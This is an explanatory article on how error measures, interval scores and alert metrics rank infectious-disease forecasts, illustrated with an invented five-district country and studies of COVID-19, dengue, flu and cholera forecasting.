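Average squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the outcomes. Raising the forecast *ŷ* slightly changes the squared error for each outcome *y* at a rate of 2(*ŷ* − *y*), and these rates average zero only when *ŷ* is the mean. Average absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, because raising the forecast by one case adds one to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts one for every outcome above it. These changes cancel when half the outcomes lie on each side.

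Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the observed count, so an error of a given size adds more to the score when the count is small. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under this measure is the median of a distribution that reweights the probability of each count *y* in proportion to 1/*y*. Held and Meyer call this target "rather exotic", although MAPE is common in flu forecasting.

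Fissler and colleagues show that forecasting the mean gives the lowest Poisson deviance on average. For the log measure, the best forecast is a number in between, about 67 in this example. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that this happens because converting the mean of logged data back to cases does not give the mean number of cases, whereas converting the median back does give the median.

Case counts often have a long upper tail, with many quiet months and a few large outbreaks, so these targets can be far apart. When a disease is rare, a district may be more likely than not to have no cases in any given month. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is then zero every month, however large the occasional outbreak is. None of the three forecasts for North exceeds its outbreak threshold of 150, even though it has a one-in-five chance of 280 cases.

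Gneiting used a simulation to show how misleading it can be to score a forecast with an error metric that doesn't suit it. He generated 100,000 values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew how the values were generated and forecast the correct mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. The pessimist won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a factor of 18 on percentage error. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the statistician's absolute error fell to 0.86, below the pessimist's.

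*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) has a milder example with five forecasters. Scoring their means by absolute error reverses the order of the best two, and scoring their medians instead restores it.

A model trained to minimise squared error is at a disadvantage in a comparison by MAE, because it estimates the mean rather than the median. Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance either which measure will be used or which quantity, such as the mean or the median, to report.

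MAPE favours low forecasts when the count is uncertain, because a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. The table for North shows this effect. Tabataba and colleagues dispute this common criticism. They note that forecasting zero and forecasting double the count both give an error of 100%, and that sMAPE is the asymmetrical measure, since a forecast of three times the count scores the same as a third of it. This is true once the count is known, but a forecaster has to choose before then.

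### Pooling all rows or scoring each district

With several months of forecasts, an evaluator can pool every row into one calculation or compute a score for each district and then average the scores. For MSE and MAE, the two methods give the same result if every district has the same number of months, because an average of equal-sized averages is the overall average. In that case, averaging by district does not reduce Capital's dominance over the small districts.

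RMSE depends on whether the evaluator takes the square root before or after combining districts. Taking it within each district first reduces the influence of the largest errors. In the invented country, with only one month of data, each district's RMSE is the size of its error, so the average of the five is the MAE and Model C has the lowest score. If the evaluator pools the rows before taking the root, Model B has the lowest score. Two papers that both report "RMSE" can have calculated it in these different ways.

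*R*² changes even more, as the example of Capital and East showed. For small districts to have a meaningful effect on the average, the evaluator has to put errors on a common scale first, by using MASE or percentages or by normalising the data. *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks* normalises the data for Guangdong, Macau and Portugal, whose populations are very different.

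An average error doesn't show which districts a model fails in. The median absolute error is 5 cases for Model C, 20 for Model A and 35 for Model B, so Model C is very accurate in a typical district. But its largest miss is 150 cases, in Capital, the same as Model A's, while Model B is never wrong by more than 80. As a percentage of the case count, the largest misses are 15% for Model C, 70% for Model A and 87.5% for Model B.

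A country with 300 districts could publish the whole distribution of errors and name the thirty districts with the largest. Some of those thirty will be on the list by chance, particularly if the test covers only a few months. If a district is among the worst in two separate years, the model probably does forecast poorly there.

### Published rankings under several measures

Tabataba and colleagues compared six versions of one mechanistic flu model on the 2013–14 season in ten US regions. In one test, each version repeatedly forecast the height of Region 1's peak as the season went on. The table shows the errors, with ranks in brackets.

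| Method | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,992 (6) | 9,839 (6) | 490% (6) | 170% (5) |
| 2 | 4,825 (5) | 9,770 (5) | 470% (5) | 140% (2) |
| 3 | 3,263 (2) | 5,147 (3) | 320% (2) | 150% (3) |
| 4 | 2,991 (1) | 4,651 (1) | 290% (1) | 110% (1) |
| 5 | 3,523 (4) | 5,335 (4) | 340% (4) | 210% (6) |
| 6 | 3,311 (3) | 4,949 (2) | 320% (3) | 150% (3) |

Method 2 ranks next to last by MAE but second by median percentage error. It must have made a few very large errors, which raise a mean but barely change a median. Method 5 shows the reverse pattern, with fewer extreme errors but a larger typical error.

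MAE and MAPE agree completely here because there was only one true peak, which makes MAPE equal to MAE divided by a constant. This test therefore could not have revealed a conflict between large and small districts. The measures also ranked the six methods in nearly the same order for forecasts only one week ahead, averaged over all ten regions.

Tabataba and colleagues propose averaging each method's ranks across measures. The result depends on which measures are included, and four of their six are percentage errors. They also average over several features of the epidemic, such as the peak and the start of the season. On that basis, Method 4 was the best in Region 1, but Method 5 was clearly better in Region 2, and they suggest choosing a method separately for each region where possible.

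A comparison from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did include large and small places. In *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time*, Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues (2022) forecast monthly cases of typhoid, Q fever and campylobacteriosis, a common infection from contaminated food and water. They trained their models on data from seven countries and tested them on regions of Australia, Israel and the United States from January to August 2018. Overall, a version of the tree-based model XGBoost that did not use the region's name had the lowest MAE, RMSE and Poisson deviance for all three diseases.

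The measures agreed less in subsets of the data, and they conflicted more often for rarer diseases. For Q fever in Israel, a different model did best on each measure: a neural network on MAE, a statistical model called GLARMA on RMSE, and XGBoost on deviance. The differences were slight, in regions that averaged about one case a month, and Dixon and colleagues reasonably say that the choice of model would make little practical difference there.

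They also compared the 20 regions with the most cases and the 20 with the fewest. In the high-case regions, XGBoost was best for campylobacteriosis and Q fever, and GLARMA was best for typhoid. Every model had smaller errors in the low-case regions, mainly because those regions had so few cases. For typhoid and Q fever, all models except GLARMA correctly forecast zero there. Israel averaged only 0.06 typhoid cases per region per month, so always forecasting zero would have given an MAE of about 0.06. For campylobacteriosis, every model forecast cases in at least 15 of the 20 low-case regions, although those regions reported none.

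Dixon and colleagues averaged their scores over time, then over regions, then over countries. Israel has six regions in the data and the United States has 51, so one Israeli region counts as much as eight or nine American ones. Averaging this way is defensible, but it affects the overall ranking as much as the choice of measure might.

Panja and colleagues calculated MAE, RMSE, MASE and sMAPE for each area and averaged them within each of their 40 datasets. They then ranked the 15 models in each dataset and averaged the ranks. Ranking stops a dataset with very large numbers, such as COVID-19 in India, from outweighing the others, but it doesn't show how much better one model was than another. Within a dataset, the areas with the most cases still dominate the average MAE and RMSE.

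In the short-term forecasts, the two pretrained models ranked highest on all four measures, but the order of the other models varied. Random forest came third by sMAPE, fourth by MASE, seventh by RMSE and eighth by MAE. The last-value baseline was last by MAE but tenth by sMAPE. For COVID-19 in Canada, random forest had about twice the MAE of Chronos-2 (134 cases against 68) but a better sMAPE (71% against 100%). Random forest was presumably more accurate than Chronos-2 when there were few cases and less accurate when there were many. These results could therefore support one model for a province with few cases and another for a province with many.

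There is also evidence that the choice between MSE and MAE matters less than this suggests. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark for time series in general, compared model rankings by the two measures in 232,200 forecasting tests. The same model came first on both measures, and the same three came last. Within single tests, the two measures put about 86% of model pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau was 0.723). But because these rankings come from one test at a time, a series with large values could not outweigh one with small values, whereas much of the conflict in the invented country comes from putting Capital and West into the same average.

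### When squared error is the right measure

Defenders of squared error can argue that a large miss is worse than many small ones. Gneiting treats a scoring function as a description of the loss from an error, in money or in harm to society, and some losses grow faster than the size of the miss. A hospital can treat ten unexpected patients by asking nurses to work overtime, but with 150 it may have to turn people away.

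Suppose each district prepares for the number of patients in the forecast and can treat 100 more. Under Model A, 40 patients in North go without care, and under Model C, 50 in Capital do. Under Model B, everybody is treated. Model B, which has the lowest MSE, is therefore the right choice here, and the health department would have chosen a worse model if it had used either MAE or MAPE.

Squared error also rewards forecasting the mean, which is useful because means add up. If ten districts each faced North's five possible outcomes, the expected national total would be 1,000 cases. The ten mean forecasts would add up to that total, but the medians would add up to only 600, and a ministry that ordered test kits for 600 cases would usually run out. Fissler and colleagues note the same advantage in insurance, where the expected claims on single policies add up to the expected claims on the whole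 portfolio. Poisson deviance also rewards the mean but gives Capital much less weight, so it is a good alternative for a ministry that needs accurate totals and also cares about small districts.

The hospital argument holds only if every district can absorb the same number of extra patients, but small districts usually have fewer spare beds and nurses. If each district can cope with 25% more patients than it prepared for, preparing with Model B's forecasts leaves about 138 people without care, nearly all of them in North, South and East. The figure is 140 with Model A and zero with Model C.

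## Scoring forecasts that give a range of outcomes

The measures described so far compare a single predicted number with the number reported. A forecaster who gives North a one-in-five chance of 280 cases provides the health department with information about risk that a single number can't convey, but the probability is harder to check. If North then reports 40 cases, the probability may still have been correct. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were accurate.

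A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the stated probabilities and the reported count, and the evaluator averages the penalties. The rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the count follows the distribution *G*. Then for any other forecast *F*, a proper rule guarantees that, if *G* is right:

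expected penalty for *G* ≤ expected penalty for *F*

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *F* is the same as *G*.

A scoring rule can easily be made improper by accident. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes one that FluSight used until its 2018–19 season, which gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. Suppose a forecaster believes that a district will have either 100 cases or 300, with equal chances, and the rule gives full marks for any forecast within 100 cases of the outcome. The forecaster can then expect full marks either way by forecasting exactly 200, a number they believe is impossible.

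### The weighted interval score, worked through for North

Most large forecasting projects now collect a median and several intervals from each team. A 95% interval runs from a lower end *l* to an upper end *u*, and the forecaster expects the count to fall inside it 95% of the time. If α is the chance of falling outside, here 0.05, the interval score is:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the count to the interval)

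The score penalizes a forecast for the width of its interval and for the distance between the interval and the observed count. That distance is zero when the count falls inside the interval. A wide interval therefore adds to the penalty every time, while a narrow one leads to a large penalty when it misses the count.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Raising *u* by one case always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the count is above *u*. The increase and the expected reduction balance when the probability of a count above *u* is α/2. For a 95% interval that probability is 2.5%, which matches the upper end an honest forecaster would report.

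The weighted interval score (WIS) combines *K* intervals with the median *m*:

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (*K* + ½)

Suppose that Model B, which forecast 120 cases for North, had also given the three intervals in the table. North reported 200 cases.

| Part of the forecast | Range | Width | Distance outside | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
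| Median | 120 | – | – | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 50% interval | 90–160 | 70 | 40 | 70 + 4 × 40 = 230 | 0.25 | 57.5 |
| 80% interval | 60–220 | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 95% interval | 30–340 | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0.025 | 7.75 |

The weighted scores add up to 121.25, and dividing by 3.5 gives a WIS of 34.6. About 11.8 of this comes from the widths of the intervals and 22.9 from the misses. If every interval shrank to the single number 120, the WIS would be 80, the same as the absolute error, so giving ranges cut Model B's penalty by more than half.

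Very wide intervals do not win either. The next table compares this forecast with two others that have the same median.

| Forecast for North | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | WIS if 200 cases | WIS if 125 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 112–128 | 105–136 | 95–150 | 67.0 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 90–160 | 60–220 | 30–340 | 34.6 | 12.5 |
| Wide | 40–260 | 10–500 | 0–900 | 47.6 | 36.9 |

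The older logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the exact outcome, whereas a forecast can earn a better WIS by being close. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and the other with a mean of 80 and less spread, when 190 beds turn out to be needed. The first gets the better logarithmic score, because its longer tail made 190 slightly less improbable, but the second gets the better WIS, at 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), according to *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the WIS seems to rank them better.

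### Coverage as a separate check

A WIS of 34.6 doesn't tell a health officer whether to trust the intervals. Coverage is easier to interpret:

coverage = number of counts inside the interval / number of forecasts

About 95% of actual outcomes should fall within a model's 95% intervals. If far fewer do, the model is overconfident, and a health department that prepared for the upper end of the interval would run short more often than it expected.

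Good coverage does not by itself show that a forecast is good. A forecaster could give a range of zero to ten million cases in 19 months out of 20, and an absurd range that misses the true count in the twentieth, and have coverage of 95%. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to a widely used software package, that forecasts can pass this kind of test and still be clearly wrong in other ways. Pooling districts can also hide poor coverage in one of them. In the invented country, overall coverage of 95% could mean 100% in four districts and 75% in Capital.

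### Large districts dominate the average again

Multiplying the count and every number in a forecast by five also multiplies the WIS by five. If the forecasts for all five districts were as good, relative to the case counts, as the medium one for North, the WIS would be 173 in Capital and 1.7 in West. Capital would make up 71% of the sum of the five scores, the same as its share of the cases.

Real forecasts behave in nearly the same way. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts for 32 countries submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For cases two weeks ahead, the WIS rose in proportion to the median forecast to the power of 0.88, so a forecast ten times as large had a WIS about 7.6 times as large. Averaging the WIS over time also gives weeks near the peak of an epidemic far more weight than quiet ones.

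Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Bracher and colleagues have defended it, arguing that it directs attention to the places and times that matter most for public health. A ministry that wants to know where most of its patients will be may well agree, but a health officer in West learns almost nothing from the average.

### Scoring on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues suggest calculating the WIS on the log(1 + count) scale used earlier for MSE. The five forecasts just described then score about 0.23 in Capital and North and 0.20 in West, so each district contributes a similar amount to the average.

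The log score works like a percentage error for small misses. It also measures how well a model forecast the growth rate, which many epidemic models try to estimate. Suppose a district has 100 cases and the number grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 223 after four weeks. A forecast that assumed a rate of 0.1 would give 149 cases, and one that assumed 0.3 would give 332. Both growth rates are off by 0.1, and both forecasts are off by 0.4 on the log scale. On the raw scale, the low forecast is off by about 73 cases and the high one by about 109, so the ordinary WIS penalises models less for underestimating growth than for overestimating it.

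The forecasts for Germany scored worst on the raw scale when they kept rising after the peak of May 2022. The log scale gave a heavier penalty than the raw scale to forecasts that missed the start of the rise in July 2021, when numbers were still low. Log scores are probably more useful for a department that wants early warning.

The log scale again works poorly for small numbers. After adding 1, an interval from 0 to 20 cases is as wide on the log scale as one from 1,000 to 21,000. The European hub's baseline model fell in the rankings because it often put some probability on zero. When Bosse and colleagues added 0.001 instead of 1, the countries with the fewest cases had the largest effect on the average score, while adding a very large number weighted countries much as the raw scale does. They suggest plotting the average score for each location to see which ones dominate. Taking square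 roots is a compromise, but large places still dominated the average.

Taking the logarithm after calculating the score, instead of before, makes the scoring rule improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the forecaster who did best under that rule understated the uncertainty by a tenth.

The choice of scale rarely changed which model did best on a single forecast, but it changed the overall rankings considerably, because the two scales weighted places and weeks differently in the average. The hub's ensemble was best on both scales.

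### Relative WIS

Evaluators can also make scores comparable by dividing them by a competitor's score. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, a study of COVID-19 in England, gives the usual method. For each pair of models, the evaluator divides one model's mean WIS by the other's. A model's relative WIS is the geometric mean of its ratios (the *M*th root of the product of *M* ratios). Many evaluators calculate each ratio only from forecasts that both models made, so that a team can't gain by skipping difficult weeks. They then divide each model's relative WIS by the baseline's, so that a value below 1 means better than the baseline.

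A relative WIS is easy to read, but it shows only that a model beat the baseline, which may itself have been poor. It can also hide poor forecasts in small districts. Suppose the baseline has a WIS of 200 in Capital and 5 in East, and a model has 150 and 8. Pooling the two districts gives a ratio of 158/205, or 0.77, so the model looks 23% better than the baseline, although it is 60% worse in East. To see this, the evaluator has to calculate the ratio for each district.

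### US COVID-19 case forecasts, 2020–2021

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) is the largest county-level test of forecasts that give a range of outcomes. It evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021. The forecasts covered the country, its states and more than 3,000 counties, one to four weeks ahead, and about 97% of them were for counties. The study compared them with a baseline that repeated the last observed value and used its own past errors to set its intervals.

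Only seven models beat this baseline for the states, and 11 did so for the country. Relative to the baseline, most teams did better for the nation than for states, and better for populous counties than for small ones, but the ensemble's relative WIS was about the same at every level.

Lopez and colleagues think chance probably explains much of the pattern. If cases occur independently and a county's expected count is four, the typical random variation is two cases, or 50%. For a state with an expected count of 40,000, it is 200 cases, or 0.5%. No model can predict this random variation, so a good model has less room to beat the baseline in a small county. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that local flu forecasts beat state ones. That finding was about which forecast a local health department should use, whereas Lopez and colleagues measured how much each forecast improved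 on a simple baseline for the same place.

One model's 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of the reported counts, and no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% at any level. Coverage was worst when cases were changing quickly. It fell below 50% for the 95% intervals while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts after the ensemble forecasts of December 2021, whose 95% intervals missed the reported counts in most places at every horizon.

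The baseline always predicted no change, but it beat most models when cases were rising or falling because its intervals were wider. Teams also tended to expect growth to continue, and they forecast increases most often for weeks that turned out to be peaks.

LNQ-ens1 had the best record, with coverage of at least 90% at every level. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record excludes two of the hardest periods. Relative WIS adjusts for missing forecasts by comparing models on the forecasts they have in common, but the coverage figures don't include this adjustment.

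Later evaluations have not overturned the main findings. In the European forecasts, which ran to December 2022, the ensemble again did best. CDC's more recent flu evaluations, described earlier, show a similar pattern. The exact coverage figures for COVID-19 forecasts are a poor guide to how a dengue or flu model would do today, because COVID-19 was a new disease with changing variants and testing rules.

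### Dengue in 2,457 Mexican municipalities

*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, shows how much an average WIS can hide. The study tested whether information about places improves dengue forecasts. This information came from Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM), which condenses data on web searches, how busy local places are, weather and air quality into 330 numbers for each location.

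The original forecasts came from TimesFM, using past dengue cases, climate data and population. A second model learned from the previous 24 months how the errors of those forecasts varied with the PDFM numbers. It predicted the next error for each municipality, and this correction was added to the original forecast. Corrections were made separately for each horizon and quantile, and the original and corrected forecasts were compared from January 2020 to August 2025.

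| Horizon | Change in mean WIS with PDFM (negative is better) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.0051 | 95% confidence interval −0.0081 to −0.0027 |
| 3 months | +0.0028 | No clear difference (p = 0.140) |
| 6 months | +0.0039 | No clear difference (p = 0.074) |

The one-month result is an improvement in the average WIS, but only 1,170 of the 2,457 municipalities (47.6%) improved. In the median municipality, the WIS got worse by 0.0013. The average improved because the gains across municipalities totaled 17.61, while the losses totaled 5.10. That is about 0.015 for each municipality that improved, compared with 0.004 for each of the others.

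Muslim and colleagues then grouped the results by how many cases each municipality had in the month being forecast. One month ahead, the WIS improved by only 0.0012 where there were no cases, but by 0.0172 to 0.0266 in the low-, medium- and high-case groups. These figures imply that roughly four in five of the monthly counts were zero, so the overall average mostly describes places without dengue. The WIS improved in 38.9% of municipalities in the zero-case group and in 64.6% to 72.1% in the other three.

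Three months ahead, PDFM gave no average gain, but its effect varied with the number of cases. It made forecasts worse by 0.0065 where no cases occurred and better in the medium- and high-case groups. Muslim and colleagues explain that the PDFM numbers, which they held fixed, identify places suitable for dengue. The correction therefore helps when an outbreak occurs and predicts slightly too many cases when one doesn't.

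The size of a 0.0051 improvement in WIS depends on whether Muslim and colleagues calculated the score from case counts or from their logarithms, which they do not state. Logarithms seem more likely, because the changes were similar in the low- and high-case groups, whereas raw counts would normally have produced much larger changes in the high-case group. An improvement of 0.0051 is equivalent to roughly half a percent of the count if they used logarithms, or about one two-hundredth of a case per municipality per month if they used raw counts. They report only the differences between scores, not the scores themselves, so a reader can't calculate the percentage improvement.

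The main analysis used PDFM data from October 2023 for the whole period because Google had not kept older versions. The forecasts for 2020 to 2023 therefore drew on information from after their forecast origins. Repeating the test with data from October 2025 gave almost the same result, which suggests that the PDFM data reflect lasting features of each place. However, this does not show how the method would have performed with only the data available at the time.

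### The forecaster's dilemma

Muslim and colleagues conclude that PDFM helps most where dengue is actively spreading. Health departments would like to know this, but grouping forecasts by what later happened can make a bad forecast look good.

Scoring forecasts only in months with an outbreak can favour a forecaster who always predicts one. North has five equally likely outcomes of 20, 40, 60, 100 and 280 cases. Across all months, a forecaster who always gives the correct mean of 100 is wrong by 72 cases on average, while one who always forecasts 280 is wrong by 180. In outbreak months alone, when there are 280 cases, the first forecast is 180 cases too low and the second is exactly right.

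Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Their best forecaster knew everything knowable in advance. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the best forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Forecasters who expect the public to judge them only after a disaster therefore have a reason to predict disaster every time.

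The same thing happens in reverse when counts are low. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of supermarket items that sold nothing on a given day. Every forecast above zero for those items was too high, even if the forecaster had all the probabilities right. He recommends grouping by the forecast rather than by the outcome. If a model forecasts about 100 cases on fifty occasions, the average count on those occasions should be close to 100.

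In Mexico, a correction that only raised every forecast could improve scores in municipalities with cases and worsen them in those without, which is the pattern seen in the three-month forecasts. The one-month result is stronger because the mean WIS improved across all municipalities and months, and even the zero-case group improved slightly. The evidence that the gains are concentrated in outbreaks is weaker because it depends on how the municipalities were grouped. Muslim and colleagues could have grouped them by their cases in the month before the forecast, which a health department would also know. They did group health zones by earlier history in the same paper's cholera analysis.

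Lerch and colleagues also discuss a remedy for users who care mainly about large outbreaks: weighted scoring rules. One of these starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. For every possible count *z*, the CRPS compares the forecast probability of *z* cases or fewer, *F*(*z*), with what happened, which is 1 if the reported count was *z* or lower and 0 if it was higher. The weighted version multiplies each term by a weight *w*(*z*):

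weighted CRPS = sum over all *z* of *w*(*z*) × [*F*(*z*) − (1 if *y* ≤ *z*, otherwise 0)]²

For North, the health department could set the weight to 1 at or above the outbreak threshold of 150 cases and to 0 below it. The difference between 20 cases and 60 would then not affect the score, but the score would still include every month.

| Forecast for North | Score in months with 280 cases | Score in other months | Average |
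|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-five chance of 280 | 83.2 | 5.2 | 20.8 |
| Certain of 280 | 0 | 130 | 104 |
| Certain of no outbreak | 130 | 0 | 26 |

The alarmist forecast still scores best in outbreak months, but it is now by far the worst overall because its score includes four false alarms for each success. The honest forecast has the best overall score. The weights have to be fixed before the counts are known, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the original problem.

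Weighting a score toward outbreaks requires probabilistic forecasts, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for point forecasts. Weighting may also do little to help an evaluator decide which of two models is better, because outbreaks are rare and a score that concentrates on them uses less data. Lerch and colleagues point to statistical theory suggesting that the unweighted logarithmic score gives a more powerful test. However, a weighted score does show whether better forecasts of large outbreaks are worth the extra false alarms, which the Mexican averages do not.

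## Outbreak alerts: missed districts and false alarms

Whether to send fumigation crews to North is a yes-or-no question. The simplest way to get an answer from a forecast count is to raise an alert whenever it is above the district's outbreak threshold. When the real count arrives, each district and period falls into one of four groups:

| | Cases above the threshold | Cases not above the threshold |
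|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Missed outbreak | Correct silence |

Three common measures are ratios of these numbers:

recall = hits / (hits + missed outbreaks)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

accuracy = (hits + correct silences) / all districts and periods

Medical researchers usually call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value". In the invented country, every district except West had an outbreak, and the three models score as follows:

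| Model | Districts flagged | Outbreaks missed | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Capital, South | North, East | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| B | Capital | North, South, East | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| C | Capital, North, South, East | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model B has the lowest MSE but the worst alerts, because its forecasts for North, South and East are all below the threshold. Model C's large error in Capital doesn't change the alert there, because its forecast of 850 is still above Capital's threshold of 800.

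Recall counts each outbreak once, whether it has 40 cases or 1,000, so large districts no longer dominate. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) tested a statistical alarm based on clinic visits in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities. Recall was 90% in municipalities with over 100,000 people and 75% in those with up to 50,000. Overall recall was 76.6%, close to the figure for small municipalities because they are by far the most numerous. Depending on municipality size, only 34% to 38% of the warnings matched an outbreak.

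A model can reach 100% recall by flagging every district every month. Scores calculated only in outbreak periods have the same weakness. Evaluations need to report precision alongside recall because precision falls when a model raises false alarms.

### Accuracy when outbreaks are rare

Suppose a model catches 80% of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet district-weeks. The table shows the results for 10,000 district-weeks when outbreaks are rare and when they are common.

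| | Outbreaks in 1% of district-weeks | Outbreaks in 20% of district-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 1,600 |
| Missed outbreaks | 20 | 400 |
| False alarms | 495 | 400 |
| Correct silences | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Precision | 14% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92% |
| Accuracy of never raising an alert | 99% | 80% |

When outbreaks are rare, six out of seven alerts are false, yet accuracy is higher than when outbreaks are common. A system that never raised an alert would be even more accurate, at 99%.

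Published accuracy figures often need to be compared with the accuracy of always answering "no". *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* tested the system's alerts in 2020 on four kinds of decision, such as whether a province would have more outbreak months than usual. The highest accuracy for each kind ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. But only 8 of the 63 provinces had more outbreak months than usual, so answering "no" for every province would have scored 0.87 on that question. Across all four, always answering "no" would have scored between 0.80 and 0.94.

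Singh, Iderus and colleagues show the trade-off between accuracy and recall in *Optimizing Dengue Surveillance Thresholds in Malaysia* (2026). They tested rules that compare the current national count with the average for the same week in earlier years. Raising the alert level from the average to two standard deviations above it increased accuracy from 0.51 to 0.80 but reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.26. Outbreaks occurred in 16.2% of weeks, so a rule that never issued an alert would have had an accuracy of 0.84. The rule they recommended is less accurate than that, at 0.79, but its recall of 0.60 means it would give a health department some warning.

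The Brier score, which measures forecasts that give a probability of an outbreak, also depends on how common outbreaks are:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if an outbreak occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If outbreaks occur in a share *q* of periods, a forecaster who always gives the probability *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 when outbreaks occur in 20% of periods and 0.0099 when they occur in 1%. A Brier score of 0.05 would therefore be good in the first case and very bad in the second.

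### Ranking districts by risk

A health department that receives probabilities has to choose a cut-off for raising an alert. A lower cut-off catches more outbreaks and causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing one, researchers often use the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off:

false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences)

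The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen outbreak a higher probability than a randomly chosen quiet period. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The model in the table above has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both columns. Joining that point to the ends of the ROC curve with straight lines gives a ROC-AUC of 0.875 in both, although precision is 14% in one and 80% in the other. As *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, the false-positive rate divides by the number of quiet periods, so when there are many of them, many false alarms can still give a low rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for plotting precision against recall instead. Random guessing gives an area under that curve (PR-AUC) roughly equal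 to the share of periods with outbreaks, so 0.3 can be a strong result for a rare event.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that PR-AUC is generally better for rare events. They prove that it gives more credit for corrections near the top of the ranking. Suppose that two of ten districts have outbreaks, and a model ranks them second and tenth by risk. A common way to calculate PR-AUC is to take the precision at the rank of each outbreak and average the results:

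(1/2 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.35

Moving the outbreak ranked second up one place raises average precision to 0.60, while moving the one ranked tenth up one place raises it only to 0.36. ROC-AUC rises by 1/16 in either case.

This can put places with few outbreaks at a disadvantage. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with events in 5% of cases and the other in 1%. They repeatedly tried random changes to the ranking and kept the one that most improved the overall score. The ranking within the 1% group got worse when that score was PR-AUC, whereas both groups improved when it was ROC-AUC. Their tests on real data, none of it about outbreaks, gave mixed results where the groups had similar event rates, but supported the theory that PR-AUC favors the group with more events where the rates differed more. A developer who chooses a dengue model by PR-AUC may therefore improve the alerts for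 districts with frequent outbreaks while making them worse for other districts.

A department with five response teams may care only about the first five names on the list. Precision among the top *k* districts measures this:

precision at *k* = outbreaks among the *k* highest-risk districts / *k*

### Cholera in coastal India

In *Cholera Risk*, Campbell, Racault and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to identify cholera outbreaks in 40 districts on or near the Indian coast. Its inputs were satellite measurements such as sea salinity, land temperature and chlorophyll, which indicates plankton. On the test data, the model had an accuracy of 0.99 and a ROC-AUC of 0.984. It identified 221 of 247 outbreaks, a recall of 89.5%, and raised one false alarm.

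In Balasore district, the model was right 25 times out of 26, an accuracy of 96.2%, but its one mistake was to miss the district's only outbreak. It also missed the only outbreaks in Navsari and Puducherry. In Ganjam, Palakkad and several other districts with more than one outbreak in the test data, it predicted every one. Campbell and colleagues point out that a single outbreak is a weak basis for judging the model's performance in a district. They also warn that a missed outbreak could be disastrous because the community would have no time to prepare, and recommend using several performance measures together.

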